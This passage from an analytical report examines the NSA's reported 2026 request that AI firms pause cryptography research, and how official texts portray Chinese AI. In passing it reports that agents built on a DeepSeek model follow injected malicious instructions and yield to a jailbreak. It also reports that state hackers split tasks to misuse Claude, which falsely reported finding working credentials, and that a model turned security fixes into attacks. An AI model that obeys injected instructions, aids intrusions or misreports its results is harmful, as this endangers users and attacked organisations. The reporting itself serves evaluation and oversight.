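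Direction by political leaders is a better explanation, although the leaders disagreed with each other. In April, the White House chief of staff and the Treasury secretary held friendly talks with Amodei while Hegseth's lawyers called his company a threat. In November, Steve Bannon, who supports the president, complained that the day after Anthropic listed its shares, Michael had gone on television to call the company a risk. Allison's model, in which officials with different jobs pursue different goals, describes this more accurately than any theory that treats the government as a single actor.

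Fear of a real threat clearly mattered too. Mythos was good enough at hacking that its developer held it back, and officials with no stake in the contract dispute could reasonably have wanted to slow Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. That explanation would be easier to believe if the government had published its evidence once the danger had passed. Anthropic has publicly described Amazon's technique and says it now blocks it, so CAISI could release its evaluation of the safeguards without helping many attackers. But in the same month that Lutnick sent his letter, the White House told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments.

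## The NSA's request to pause cryptography research in 2026

The NSA had only a small part in the June disputes over Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, but AI was by then affecting cryptography, the agency's own field. Companies testing unreleased models found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The NSA reportedly asked them to stop this research or limit it to small teams working closely with the agency. A security agency was therefore trying to influence what AI companies study, as well as what they release.

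### What public-key encryption does

An online shop and a new customer need to agree on a shared secret key while strangers may be listening. Public-key encryption makes this possible by giving the shop two keys, one that it publishes and one that it keeps secret. Anyone can lock a message with the public key, but only the private key unlocks it. Similar mathematics produces digital signatures, which let a phone check that an update came from its manufacturer.

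In RSA, one of the oldest of these methods, the owner makes a public number by multiplying two secret primes. With the primes 3 and 11, the public key is the number 33 and the power 3. To send the number 4, the sender cubes it to get 64, divides by 33, and sends the remainder, 31. The owner raises 31 to a secret power, 7, divides by 33, and gets a remainder of 4. Anyone who can split 33 into 3 and 11 can work out the secret power. Real keys use numbers with more than 600 digits, and nobody has published a practical way to split those with an ordinary computer.

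Elliptic-curve cryptography, the other common method, relies on a different problem. Mathematicians have never proved that either problem is hard. People trust these methods because decades of attempts to break them have failed, so an AI system that is unusually good at mathematics poses a new kind of danger. A manufacturer can fix a software flaw with an update, but a weakness in the mathematics affects every product that uses the method, and the only lasting fix may be to replace the method. Researchers have known since the 1990s that a large quantum computer would break both methods, so NIST issued standards for post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematics and should withstand such computers.

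Replacing the encryption does not protect messages that somebody has already recorded. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* explains that intelligence agencies, including American ones, store encrypted data hoping to read it later. A new mathematical attack could let the NSA read years of foreign messages and let China or Russia read years of American ones.

### From private reports to public warnings

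| When in 2026 | Event | How outsiders know |
|---|---|---|
| From the summer | AI companies tell the NSA and CAISI about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics of code-breaking | A news report without named sources; Anthropic and OpenAI later confirm that they told the government about weaknesses |
| Weeks before December | The NSA asks OpenAI and Anthropic to pause or confine the research | Unnamed people familiar with the matter |
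| 30 November | Anthropic publishes a different result, on lattice cryptography | Published papers |
| 2 December | The NSA issues a warning, and a calmer statement with two other offices | Official statements |
| 3 December | NIST comments briefly, and a British official refers to a new discovery | An official statement and a named official |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI describe their findings in general terms | A joint company statement |
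| 6 December | Axios reports that the government had known since the summer | A news report without named sources |

According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had told the government that they had not cracked encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. In a more careful joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some widely used cryptography. They said the weaknesses had always existed and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

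Accounts differ on whether the NSA asked for a halt to cryptography research or only for limits on who could do it. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, summarises a New York Times story in which the agency asked OpenAI and Anthropic to halt the work and to confine any further research to a small team that coordinated closely with it. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, which summarises a story by the German outlet heise, also reports a request to pause, but explains it as a request to do such research only through such teams. VandeHei attributes the request to the Trump administration and leaves open whether every company complied.

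If the companies stopped completely, nobody, including the NSA, would learn anything new from them. If small teams continued the research under NSA supervision, the agency would be among the first to see the results. Outsiders don't know which the agency preferred, or whether it first asked for a halt and then settled for supervision.

The NSA, Anthropic and OpenAI have not publicly confirmed the request. *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), an AFP story in Khaleej Times, said that the NSA did not immediately respond to questions and that the joint statement appeared to show the companies were still running encryption tests. The companies wrote, in the present tense, "We test our models' cryptographic capabilities". This is weak evidence that they refused the request, because a small team working with the NSA could also run such tests.

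### Anthropic's lattice result

Anthropic's papers of 30 November caused confusion because they also described an AI discovery about encryption. A lattice is a regular grid of points. Lattice cryptography uses lattices with hundreds of dimensions, where finding the point nearest a given location is extremely hard. Two of the main post-quantum standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, use lattices with extra algebraic structure. This structure makes keys smaller but might also give an attacker something to exploit.

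An unreleased Claude model found a new approach to some of this mathematics, and Anthropic said it was now somewhat less confident in the standards over the long run. The Free Press Journal's *NSA Urges Faster Shift To Post-Quantum Cryptography Amid AI-Driven Encryption Concerns* reports several cryptographers' reactions. Noah Stephens-Davidowitz of Cornell said running the attack on lattice schemes would take an unrealistic amount of computing. Christopher Peikert of the University of Michigan said Anthropic had found no improved attack on the standards themselves, and that lattices without the extra structure now looked more secure.

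Ollie Whitehouse, the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told reporters on 3 December that the secret findings were "different from the theoretical threat that was outlined earlier in the week", according to an Associated Press story carried by WSVN. The Financial Times quoted him as calling the discovery behind the concern new and valid. He is the best public source for the claim that something serious happened, because he is a named official outside the US government. However, his agency is a close partner of the NSA.

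Publication also lets outsiders judge how serious a finding is. Within days of the lattice papers, an independent panel of cryptographers had assessed the attack and could tell people how worried to be, but nobody could do that for the secret findings. The comparison is a little unfair to the NSA, since Anthropic could safely publish the lattice result only because it was so far from practical use.

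Anthropic published cryptography research some weeks after the NSA had reportedly asked it to pause such work. The agency may have seen the papers and had no objection, its request may have covered only the older encryption methods, or Anthropic may have gone ahead regardless.

### Two government statements on one day

In its own press release on 2 December, the NSA said that recent discoveries by AI companies, alongside quantum computing, posed "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. The same day, the NSA, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and CISA said in a joint statement that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography in use. A Reuters story in the Straits Times, *‘Do not ignore this’*, described US officials' statements as conflicting.

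The statements can both be true. By the usual estimate, breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key takes about 2¹¹² steps, so a machine that performs a billion billion steps per second would need about 165 million years. Suppose an AI model found a shortcut that reduced the work to 2⁹⁵ steps. This figure is invented, since nobody has published the real one. The same machine would still need about 1,250 years, so bank accounts would still be safe. But a second shortcut that reduced the work by the same factor would cut the time to three and a half days, so a code-breaking agency would have good reason to be alarmed.

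The two statements also had different audiences. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* notes that the NSA addressed its warning to the owners, operators and vendors of systems that handle intelligence, military command and classified data. If an office needs four years to replace its encryption and its messages have to stay secret for 20 years, it should worry about any attack that becomes practical within 24 years, because an enemy can record a message on the last day of the old system and decrypt it later. The risk is much lower for someone who can change a password tomorrow.

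The joint statement is less reassuring than it sounds. A threat that is not "immediate and widespread" could still be immediate for a few targets, for example if a rich government could afford to break one important key at a time. The British government said more plainly that there was "no imminent risk" to everyday encryption.

The two American statements left out which methods were weak, how much work an attack would take, whether it needed a quantum computer, and whether anyone abroad knew of it. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, gave the clearest hint when he wrote on X that his company had been "briefed on something" and told a user to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was vulnerable. However, post-quantum cryptography is designed to replace those methods, so he may have been giving general advice.

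The NSA's technical instructions offer indirect evidence. iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration* reports that the agency still requires ML-KEM and ML-DSA, at their highest settings, for every level of classification. The NSA seems to trust these lattice-based methods with American secrets despite Anthropic's result. It also lets organisations that can't upgrade yet use an older set of methods, which includes RSA and elliptic curves, as long as they record those systems in a plan for fixing them. That would be odd if the agency thought anyone could already break the older methods easily.

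NIST, which sets the civilian encryption standards, signed neither statement. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), Christopher Soghoian, a privacy and security researcher, points out that the agency posted a single comment late on 3 December, named no algorithms, and did not link to the comment from its home page. Most academic cryptographers were silent too. As Soghoian understands it, those who know the details had to promise secrecy and would risk losing access to the biggest event in their field if they spoke.

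This left the NSA as the most useful source of technical information, although many cryptographers distrust it for reasons beyond the disputes of the 1970s. In 2013 leaked documents suggested that the agency had planted a weakness in a random number generator that NIST had made a standard. NIST later withdrew the generator. People who remember this may hesitate to adopt new encryption on the NSA's advice. A detailed explanation from NIST or from independent cryptographers would probably persuade more of them.

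### Would a pause help?

The main argument for a pause is the risk of theft. According to VandeHei, some intelligence officials fear that China could steal the companies' work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption. A mathematical method is much easier to steal than a model, because it may fit in a few pages and a spy could memorise the main idea. Even a hint about which encryption method is weak would show other researchers where to look. VandeHei adds that the companies are responsible for their own security, and CBS News notes that outsiders have recently hacked some of them.

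Defenders also need time. The American and British authorities want organisations to finish the change by the start of 2031. Cloudflare moved its deadline from 2029 to 2027 after its briefing, and Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now. Even these companies, which know more about the danger than almost anyone, need months. Smaller organisations mostly have to wait for their suppliers.

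The case against a pause is that other people will find the same weaknesses. The joint statement cites Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, computing's top prize, and who argues that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The two competing companies found weaknesses separately within months of each other, so a third could probably do so too. The government also seems to expect this. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* reports that the three offices' statement predicted widespread use of such abilities, including by criminals and foreign adversaries.

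The time a pause would gain depends on how far behind the rivals are. Suppose defenders need 12 months to replace the weak encryption, and a rival would need 18 months to find an attack on its own but could steal one after 6. If a pause prevents the theft, the defenders finish in time. If the rival could find the attack on its own within 6 months, the pause gains nothing, and the defenders know less about the attack they face. Nobody outside the government and the companies has the information to tell which case applies, and officials may not know either.

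A pause is also risky even if no rival is close. A company that stops testing its models' code-breaking ability might unknowingly release a model that can break encryption. The new standards need testing as much as the old ones. In 2022 two Belgian researchers broke SIKE, a post-quantum method that NIST was still considering, in about an hour on an ordinary computer. It would be a serious mistake to move the world's encryption to new mathematics while discouraging the people best able to find its faults.

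The companies and the NSA agree on much. Anthropic and OpenAI said they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their strongest models, and that they would not publish their methods. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. Goldwasser's argument, as the companies paraphrase it, is against slowing the research, but it does not obviously rule out doing the research in small, well-guarded teams. Such teams seem better than a complete halt, provided someone other than the NSA also sees the results.

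### Was the NSA protecting its ability to break codes?

The NSA publicly warned everyone, including its foreign targets, that some current encryption was weak. Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptography researcher at Florida Atlantic University, called such a warning "quite rare" in Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*. If the agency had mainly wanted to exploit the findings, its best course would have been to say nothing in public, because it would benefit from knowing about a weakness that its targets had not heard of.

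However, the NSA lost less by issuing the warning than it might seem. The agency was already promoting post-quantum encryption, and NSA announcements from 1 October include new measures to speed up the change. Executive Order 14412, which President Trump signed in June, had moved the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030. The agency had therefore already accepted that many of its targets would eventually use stronger encryption. It can also still use any new attack on messages it has already recorded and on foreign targets that are slow to upgrade.

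The progress was also becoming harder to keep secret. At least three companies knew about it, and rumours that Anthropic had broken RSA were circulating before the warning. The simpler explanation for the warning's timing is that the NSA needed some months to check the findings and prepare its advice. A more cynical explanation is that it decided to warn people once the secret was about to get out, but nothing published shows that it reasoned this way.

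The NSA's wish to preserve its code-breaking ability is therefore a poor explanation for the warning. It could partly explain the request and the silence about which methods are weak, but fear of theft explains those just as well. Keeping China from obtaining an attack protects American secrets and preserves an American advantage, so it served both of the NSA's missions.

A desire for access and control explains the request better. In a June memorandum, the president had told intelligence and defence agencies to form "deep, proactive partnerships" with AI companies (Defense One, 2026), and close coordination between research teams and the NSA would be such a partnership. The agency would see new results early and have a say in who else saw them. This arrangement could also be the safest, since few organisations know more about guarding code-breaking secrets.

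The White House does not seem to have treated the companies' objection as defiance. On 5 December it shared their joint statement on X, including the passage against slowing research. The same day, Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, praised cooperation between the companies and the government. Either the pause was already over, or officials cared more about avoiding panic than about winning the argument.

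### Disclosures that would settle the matter

The text of the request, if there was one, would show whether the NSA wanted a halt or supervision, which research it meant, and whether anyone at the White House had approved the request. The companies could release a summary without describing any mathematics.

Anthropic and OpenAI said they would not publish their exact discovery timelines, so outsiders can't tell how long the government waited before warning people. A three-week gap would suggest urgency, but the government would need to explain a five-month gap, because organisations were still buying equipment with the old encryption during that time.

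Once most important systems have replaced the weak methods, officials could name them and say how much computing an attack needed in December 2026. Outside cryptographers could then judge whether "a significant threat" was a fair description. Someone else may publish the same result before the government does.

It will take longer to learn whether the NSA knew of the weaknesses before the companies reported them. If it did, it had a reason unrelated to China to discourage outside research, and its request would look much more like an attempt to protect its own methods. There is no public evidence that it knew. Proof either way would be in the agency's files, which could stay classified for decades.

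## How official texts portray rivals in AI, and what the evidence shows

The main argument for pausing cryptography research in 2026 was that China might steal the results. President Trump also cited the American lead over China when he postponed signing his AI order in May. It matters whether American officials describe China accurately, because so much policy depends on those descriptions.

Official texts often mix claims about what Chinese AI can do, what China's leaders want from it, and what Chinese companies and hackers are doing now. Anyone can check a claim about capability by downloading and testing a Chinese model. Outsiders can only infer intentions from plans, spending and speeches. Claims about theft rest on evidence such as server logs, which usually only the victim and the government have.

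### The 2021 commission

Much of the current language goes back to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018. In its final report of March 2021, the commission warned that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade if trends did not change. It recommended that Congress double civilian spending on AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired the commission, whose fifteen members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google. These executives understood the technology better than most officials did, and their companies could expect to sell a lot of cloud computing if Congress followed the commission's advice.

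The commission held its early meetings in private. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, sued the commission for its records in 2019, and a federal judge ruled that the commission had to answer requests for documents. In June 2020 the judge ruled that the commission also had to open its meetings to the public. By then the commission had sent Congress an interim report.

Nobody can judge the commission's forecast yet, because the decade ends in 2031. Because of the condition about trends, the commission could also claim to have been right whatever happens.

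### Two threat assessments

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) publishes an annual threat assessment on behalf of all US intelligence agencies. ODNI (2025) judged that China "almost certainly" had a national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. The agencies use "almost certainly" for a probability of at least 95%. The date comes from a 2017 Chinese government plan to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The assessment paraphrases the plan fairly, although "displace" makes an industrial target sound slightly aggressive.

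The 2025 text called Chinese firms world leaders in voice and image recognition and in mass surveillance. It was less definite about military plans, saying that China's armed forces "probably" planned to use language models to create fake news and help with hacking. As evidence of theft, it cited a 2021 figure that up to 80% of American economic espionage cases involved Chinese entities. Chinese spying is extensive, but that share depends partly on where investigators look. Under a programme that ran from 2018 to 2022, the Justice Department told prosecutors to give priority to Chinese cases.

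A year later, ODNI (2026) called China "the most capable competitor" in AI and dropped the words "almost certainly" from its statement that China aims to displace the United States by 2030. The AI section also gave less detail about China's actions, no longer mentioning stolen technology or the Chinese military's plans for language models.

Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) noted that the 2026 assessment also left out disinformation. Gabbard (2026), then the Director of National Intelligence, cited Trump's National Security Strategy and then told senators that the assessment followed a set "structure of priorities". If the White House set those priorities, the omission is better evidence of political direction than of a decline in Chinese propaganda.

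According to the same assessment, America's lead in AI is driving other powers to build competing industries. Some of the competition the agencies warn about is therefore a response to American success, which supports the argument that racing makes an opponent more likely to race.

### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan ordered CAISI to evaluate Chinese models and publish the results. Two months later, CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks. CAISI also tested agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks for a user. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions that led them away from the user's task. When CAISI used a common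 jailbreak, that model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

These are useful warnings for anyone considering DeepSeek, but they are evidence of weak security rather than hostile intent. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick blurred that distinction in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, where he presented the results as "American vs. adversary AI" and called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI itself also found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Communist Party narratives four times as often as American models did. In November it gave a model from Moonshot, another Chinese company, a "CCP alignment score". Chinese censorship does affect these models, but censored answers about Tiananmen Square are a different problem from an agent that downloads malware.

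CAISI's reports in 2026 were plainer. CAISI (2026) assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro with a method borrowed from exam marking, which scores each model for ability and each task for difficulty. The difference between the two scores determines the model's odds of success, and a lead of 400 points multiplies those odds by 10. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so on a task where V4 has a 50% chance of success, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. V4 was about level with GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier.

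DeepSeek's own figures put V4 level with American models that were only two months old. CAISI reached a different figure because it chose different tests. V4 nearly matched GPT-5.5 on one mathematics competition (97% against 100%) but was far behind in abstract reasoning (46% against 79%). CAISI's figure is more believable than DeepSeek's because CAISI committed to its tests in advance, and two of them were not public, so DeepSeek would have had trouble training for them. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* still suspected a political agenda, because CAISI's chart shows the gap widening while an index by Artificial Analysis, a private testing company, shows it holding steady.

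In July 2026, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested the hacking ability of Moonshot's Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Given 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, while the best American models did so for about 20. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards but didn't need to do this for K3, because its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting the attacks.

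This report was CAISI's second on a Chinese model since the White House told it in June to stop publishing, so the instruction probably applied mainly to American models.

### How far behind is China?

Other researchers have measured the gap by how long ago a leading closed model reached the best open-weight model's current score. This is a fair guide to the gap between the countries, because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one index of general ability. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and one finding in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* cover only hacking. Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, used scores from Artificial Analysis for *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

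| Measured by | Date | Ability measured | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | 3 months on average |
| CAISI | May 2026 | General, with a fifth of the weight on hacking | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 through most of 2025 |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
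| Raschka | December 2026 | General | About 3 months |

All these estimates put China behind, but only by months. CAISI's estimate of the lag is among the longest, whereas an agency trying to exaggerate the Chinese threat would likely report a shorter one. But CAISI's parent, the Commerce Department, also promotes American products, so it has a reason to say they are ahead. Part of the difference between the estimates is probably due to CAISI's private tests and to hacking, where Chinese models seem to lag further than in general ability.

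The gap also changes quickly. Artificial Analysis ranked K3 third in the world in July, but newer American models had pushed it down to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). In the article, Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, calls the gap "narrow and fragile". All the measurements leave out models that companies have built but not released, so outsiders don't know how far apart the laboratories are.

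A model that is months behind the leading models can still do harm. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received them, for about $1,000 each. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, calls Chinese advanced AI "a serious and growing threat". Nine months earlier Lutnick had said that DeepSeek was far behind. Both descriptions can be right, because the danger from a free hacking tool depends on what it can do rather than on how it compares with other models.

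### Does China want superintelligence?

The AI passages in the two threat assessments do not describe China as racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. But Jacob Helberg, a member of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, told Reuters that China was racing towards general AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. In November 2024 the commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build such AI.

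People who agree with Helberg can point to Chinese companies. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said the company's aim is general AI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, set out a path to superintelligence in September 2025. William Hannas, a former CIA official at Georgetown University, cites Chinese scientific papers to argue that the state also supports research on general AI, partly through brain-inspired methods that Americans tend to overlook.

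Sceptics reply that a company's ambition is different from a national programme. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University argues that there is little evidence of a Chinese race to superintelligence and that American talk of one could help start it. ODNI's 2026 assessment gives the sceptics some support, since it describes China as driving AI adoption "at scale", which means using the technology widely.

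If Chinese leaders wanted superintelligence above all else, they would probably concentrate the country's scarce advanced chips in one or two laboratories. Instead, at least half a dozen companies are competing, which looks more like ordinary industrial policy. But leaders can change their minds, particularly after Mythos showed what a strong model can do to computer networks, so evidence about their intentions from 2024 or 2025 may already be out of date.

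### Spies and hackers

The best-documented theft was by Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who copied more than a thousand confidential files in 2022 and 2023 while secretly working with two Chinese technology companies. The files concerned Google's AI chips and the software that connects them into supercomputers, rather than model weights. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Defence lawyers could challenge the evidence in open court, which is not possible with an intelligence assessment.

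In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The hackers pretended to be security testers and split the attack into harmless-looking tasks. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, while people stepped in for a few important decisions. Only a small number of the attacks succeeded, and Claude sometimes reported finding passwords that didn't work.

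Security researchers complained that Anthropic had not published the technical traces they needed to check its account. Anthropic gains from being seen as vigilant, but it had to admit that hackers had used its product to break into other people's networks, so it is unlikely to have invented the story. The hackers chose an American model, which suggests they didn't think a Chinese one was good enough at the time.

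### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities. Companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. Chinese companies are accused of distilling American models without permission, using false accounts. Defense One (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold 16 million exchanges with Claude.

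The White House joined in on 23 April, when Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused mostly Chinese groups of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). His memo named no companies. Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* reports that he also conceded that the copies don't match the full abilities of the originals. The groups were asking a commercial service for answers in ways its owners had forbidden, but the same article describes them as cracking into American networks.

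On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, which named six Chinese companies and called distillation the "core" of those companies' development strategy. The agencies also judged that the Chinese government "likely" knew about the campaigns. Intelligence agencies normally use "likely" to mean a probability of 55% to 80%, and knowing about the campaigns is a much weaker charge than ordering them.

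Some of the details can't be right. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled twelve American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train its R1 and V3 models. The twelve include GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September. R1 came out in January 2025, before either of them. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3, but then the dates they give for the distillation are wrong.

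The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI gives away. It also includes Claude Fable 5, which supposedly supplied "significant" data for Kimi K3. Fable 5 was on sale for three days in June before the export controls, and for about two weeks between their removal and K3's release on 16 July. Moonshot could have used Fable 5's answers to refine K3 in the last stage of training, but it could hardly have used them to build the model.

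The accusation may still be true despite these mistakes, since the companies had reported the same practice months earlier. The word "core" is harder to accept. If DeepSeek collected 10 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from American models, they would make up less than 0.1% of the 14.8 trillion tokens V3 learned from. Distillation could still matter a lot, because a small amount of well-chosen text at the end of training can greatly improve a model's reasoning. But the agencies' totals of "billions of tokens" and "millions" of requests are too vague to show how much it mattered.

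The agencies also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the cost of acquiring data. DeepSeek had disclosed in its technical report that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments, including those on data, but had not mentioned American models as a source of data.

One security argument against distillation is that copied abilities may reach China's armed forces, which can draw on civilian technology under a policy called military-civil fusion. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) treats this as the strongest reason for the government to act. The April memo adds that copying strips out safeguards, and CAISI's test of K3 did find the model's safeguards weak.

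Among other remedies, the agencies advise companies to give suspected distillers worse answers without telling them, which is a new kind of secrecy. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists round-the-clock use and a sudden jump to maximum usage among the warning signs. A university laboratory running a large experiment might show the same signs, and if it were given worse answers, it would have no way to learn that its results were unreliable.

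### Model weights and RAND's security levels

Someone who stole a model's weights would have the model itself and would not need to ask it millions of questions to imitate it. No foreign state is publicly known to have stolen a frontier model's weights, but this is only modest reassurance because spies try to avoid detection. The known leaks came from people with legitimate access. In 2023 somebody posted Meta's first Llama model online after the company had shared it with researchers, and in 2024 an employee of a customer leaked a model belonging to the French company Mistral.

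RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the US government, set out a common scale of five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Each level is meant to stop an attacker with roughly the resources in the table.

| Security level | Attacker it should stop | Rough resources of the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
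| 3 | A criminal gang or an insider | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state's ordinary operations | 100 experts, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | A leading state's top-priority operations | 1,000 experts, several years, $1 billion |

RAND thought that no company could reach level 5 at the time, and that doing so would take years and help from the security agencies. This is an evidence-based argument for giving the agencies a larger role inside private laboratories, and it also benefits people who sell security.

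*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 experts from industry, government and elsewhere, who ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI as the top priority. The study also recommends that the government share classified intelligence with laboratories and help to vet their staff. Three of the researchers work for Irregular, a company that tests AI security, and disclosed that it might profit from the recommendations. Independent reviewers checked the study with that in mind. No US threat assessment includes a comparable statement of what the agencies might gain.

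### From company letters to official warnings

An official made the first prominent accusation about distillation. In early 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models (Michigan Public, 2026). The evidence presumably came from industry, because only the company that runs a model, or its cloud provider, can see who is querying it.

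Companies then supplied most of the public detail. In February 2026, OpenAI wrote to the House committee on China about DeepSeek's methods, and Anthropic accused three laboratories of trying to "illicitly extract Claude's capabilities". Two months later, Kratsios wrote of campaigns to "extract capabilities from American AI models", and in September the NSA and its partners used similar wording. Outside experts also relied on the companies' accounts. Toner (2026) cited reports by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in Senate testimony in April, and Mahmood repeated OpenAI's charges to the same House committee.

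The vocabulary also became harsher. Sacks had simply called the technique distilling, but the companies' reports called it an "attack". In April a House committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would allow sanctions against those responsible. The security agencies joined last, more than a year and a half after Sacks. If they had been using distillation to win new powers, they would probably have started sooner. Company interests explain the order of events better, but it is also possible that the victims simply noticed first and told the government.

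### How companies use the China argument

Companies have also cited China when they wanted something from the government. On 13 March 2025, OpenAI warned the officials drafting the AI Action Plan that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". ODNI also used the 2030 date in its assessment that month. Google told the officials that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global competition.

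*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes both submissions as examples of what it calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, argues that this belief rests on three doubtful assumptions: that a lead will last, that rules slow companies down a great deal, and that moving faster makes a country safer. He challenges the first by citing a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese models from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. If a lead disappears that quickly, a country gains little by giving up safety to extend it.

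This is a good argument against deregulation, but Abiri is less convincing when he concludes that the belief survives because it serves companies and politicians. The shrinking gap he cites also gives an honest official reason to worry about China, and quotations chosen to illustrate a theory can't show how often companies argue this way.

In the 2026 dispute over open-weight models, companies cited China as a reason for more rules. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that both companies warned officials that powerful open-weight models are risky. Dario Amodei of Anthropic pointed out that developers can't recall such models, which is equally true of American ones. But tighter rules would also hurt competitors such as China's Moonshot, whose K3 model costs much less to use than the leading American models.

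Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's technology chief, told Axios in *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) that the American companies would hardly lobby against open-weight models unless they feared the competition. Mozilla has long promoted open software, so he also had an interest in the dispute. Sacks warned the rules could entrench the largest companies. OpenAI, which has released an open-weight model, said Chinese advances were "not an argument against openness".

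Within weeks, Kimi K3 was cited in support of opposite causes. Sacks used it to argue against slowing American developers with heavy regulation, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. A Bloomberg columnist, quoted in Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China’s burgeoning AI efforts*, called Chinese progress a "gift" to American companies that oppose regulation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted Chinese models to meet the same standards as American ones, although the government had not yet written detailed safety standards for American models.

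### Wording and motive

Systematic studies of language that frames AI as a competition are rare, and the best-known one covers journalism. In 2020 Andrew Imbrie and colleagues at Georgetown University analysed more than 4,000 English-language articles about AI from a seven-year period and identified those that used this framing. The number of such articles grew, but their share of all articles about AI fell. A similar study of official documents would need to include those that never mention China, because the share cannot be calculated from documents about rivalry alone.

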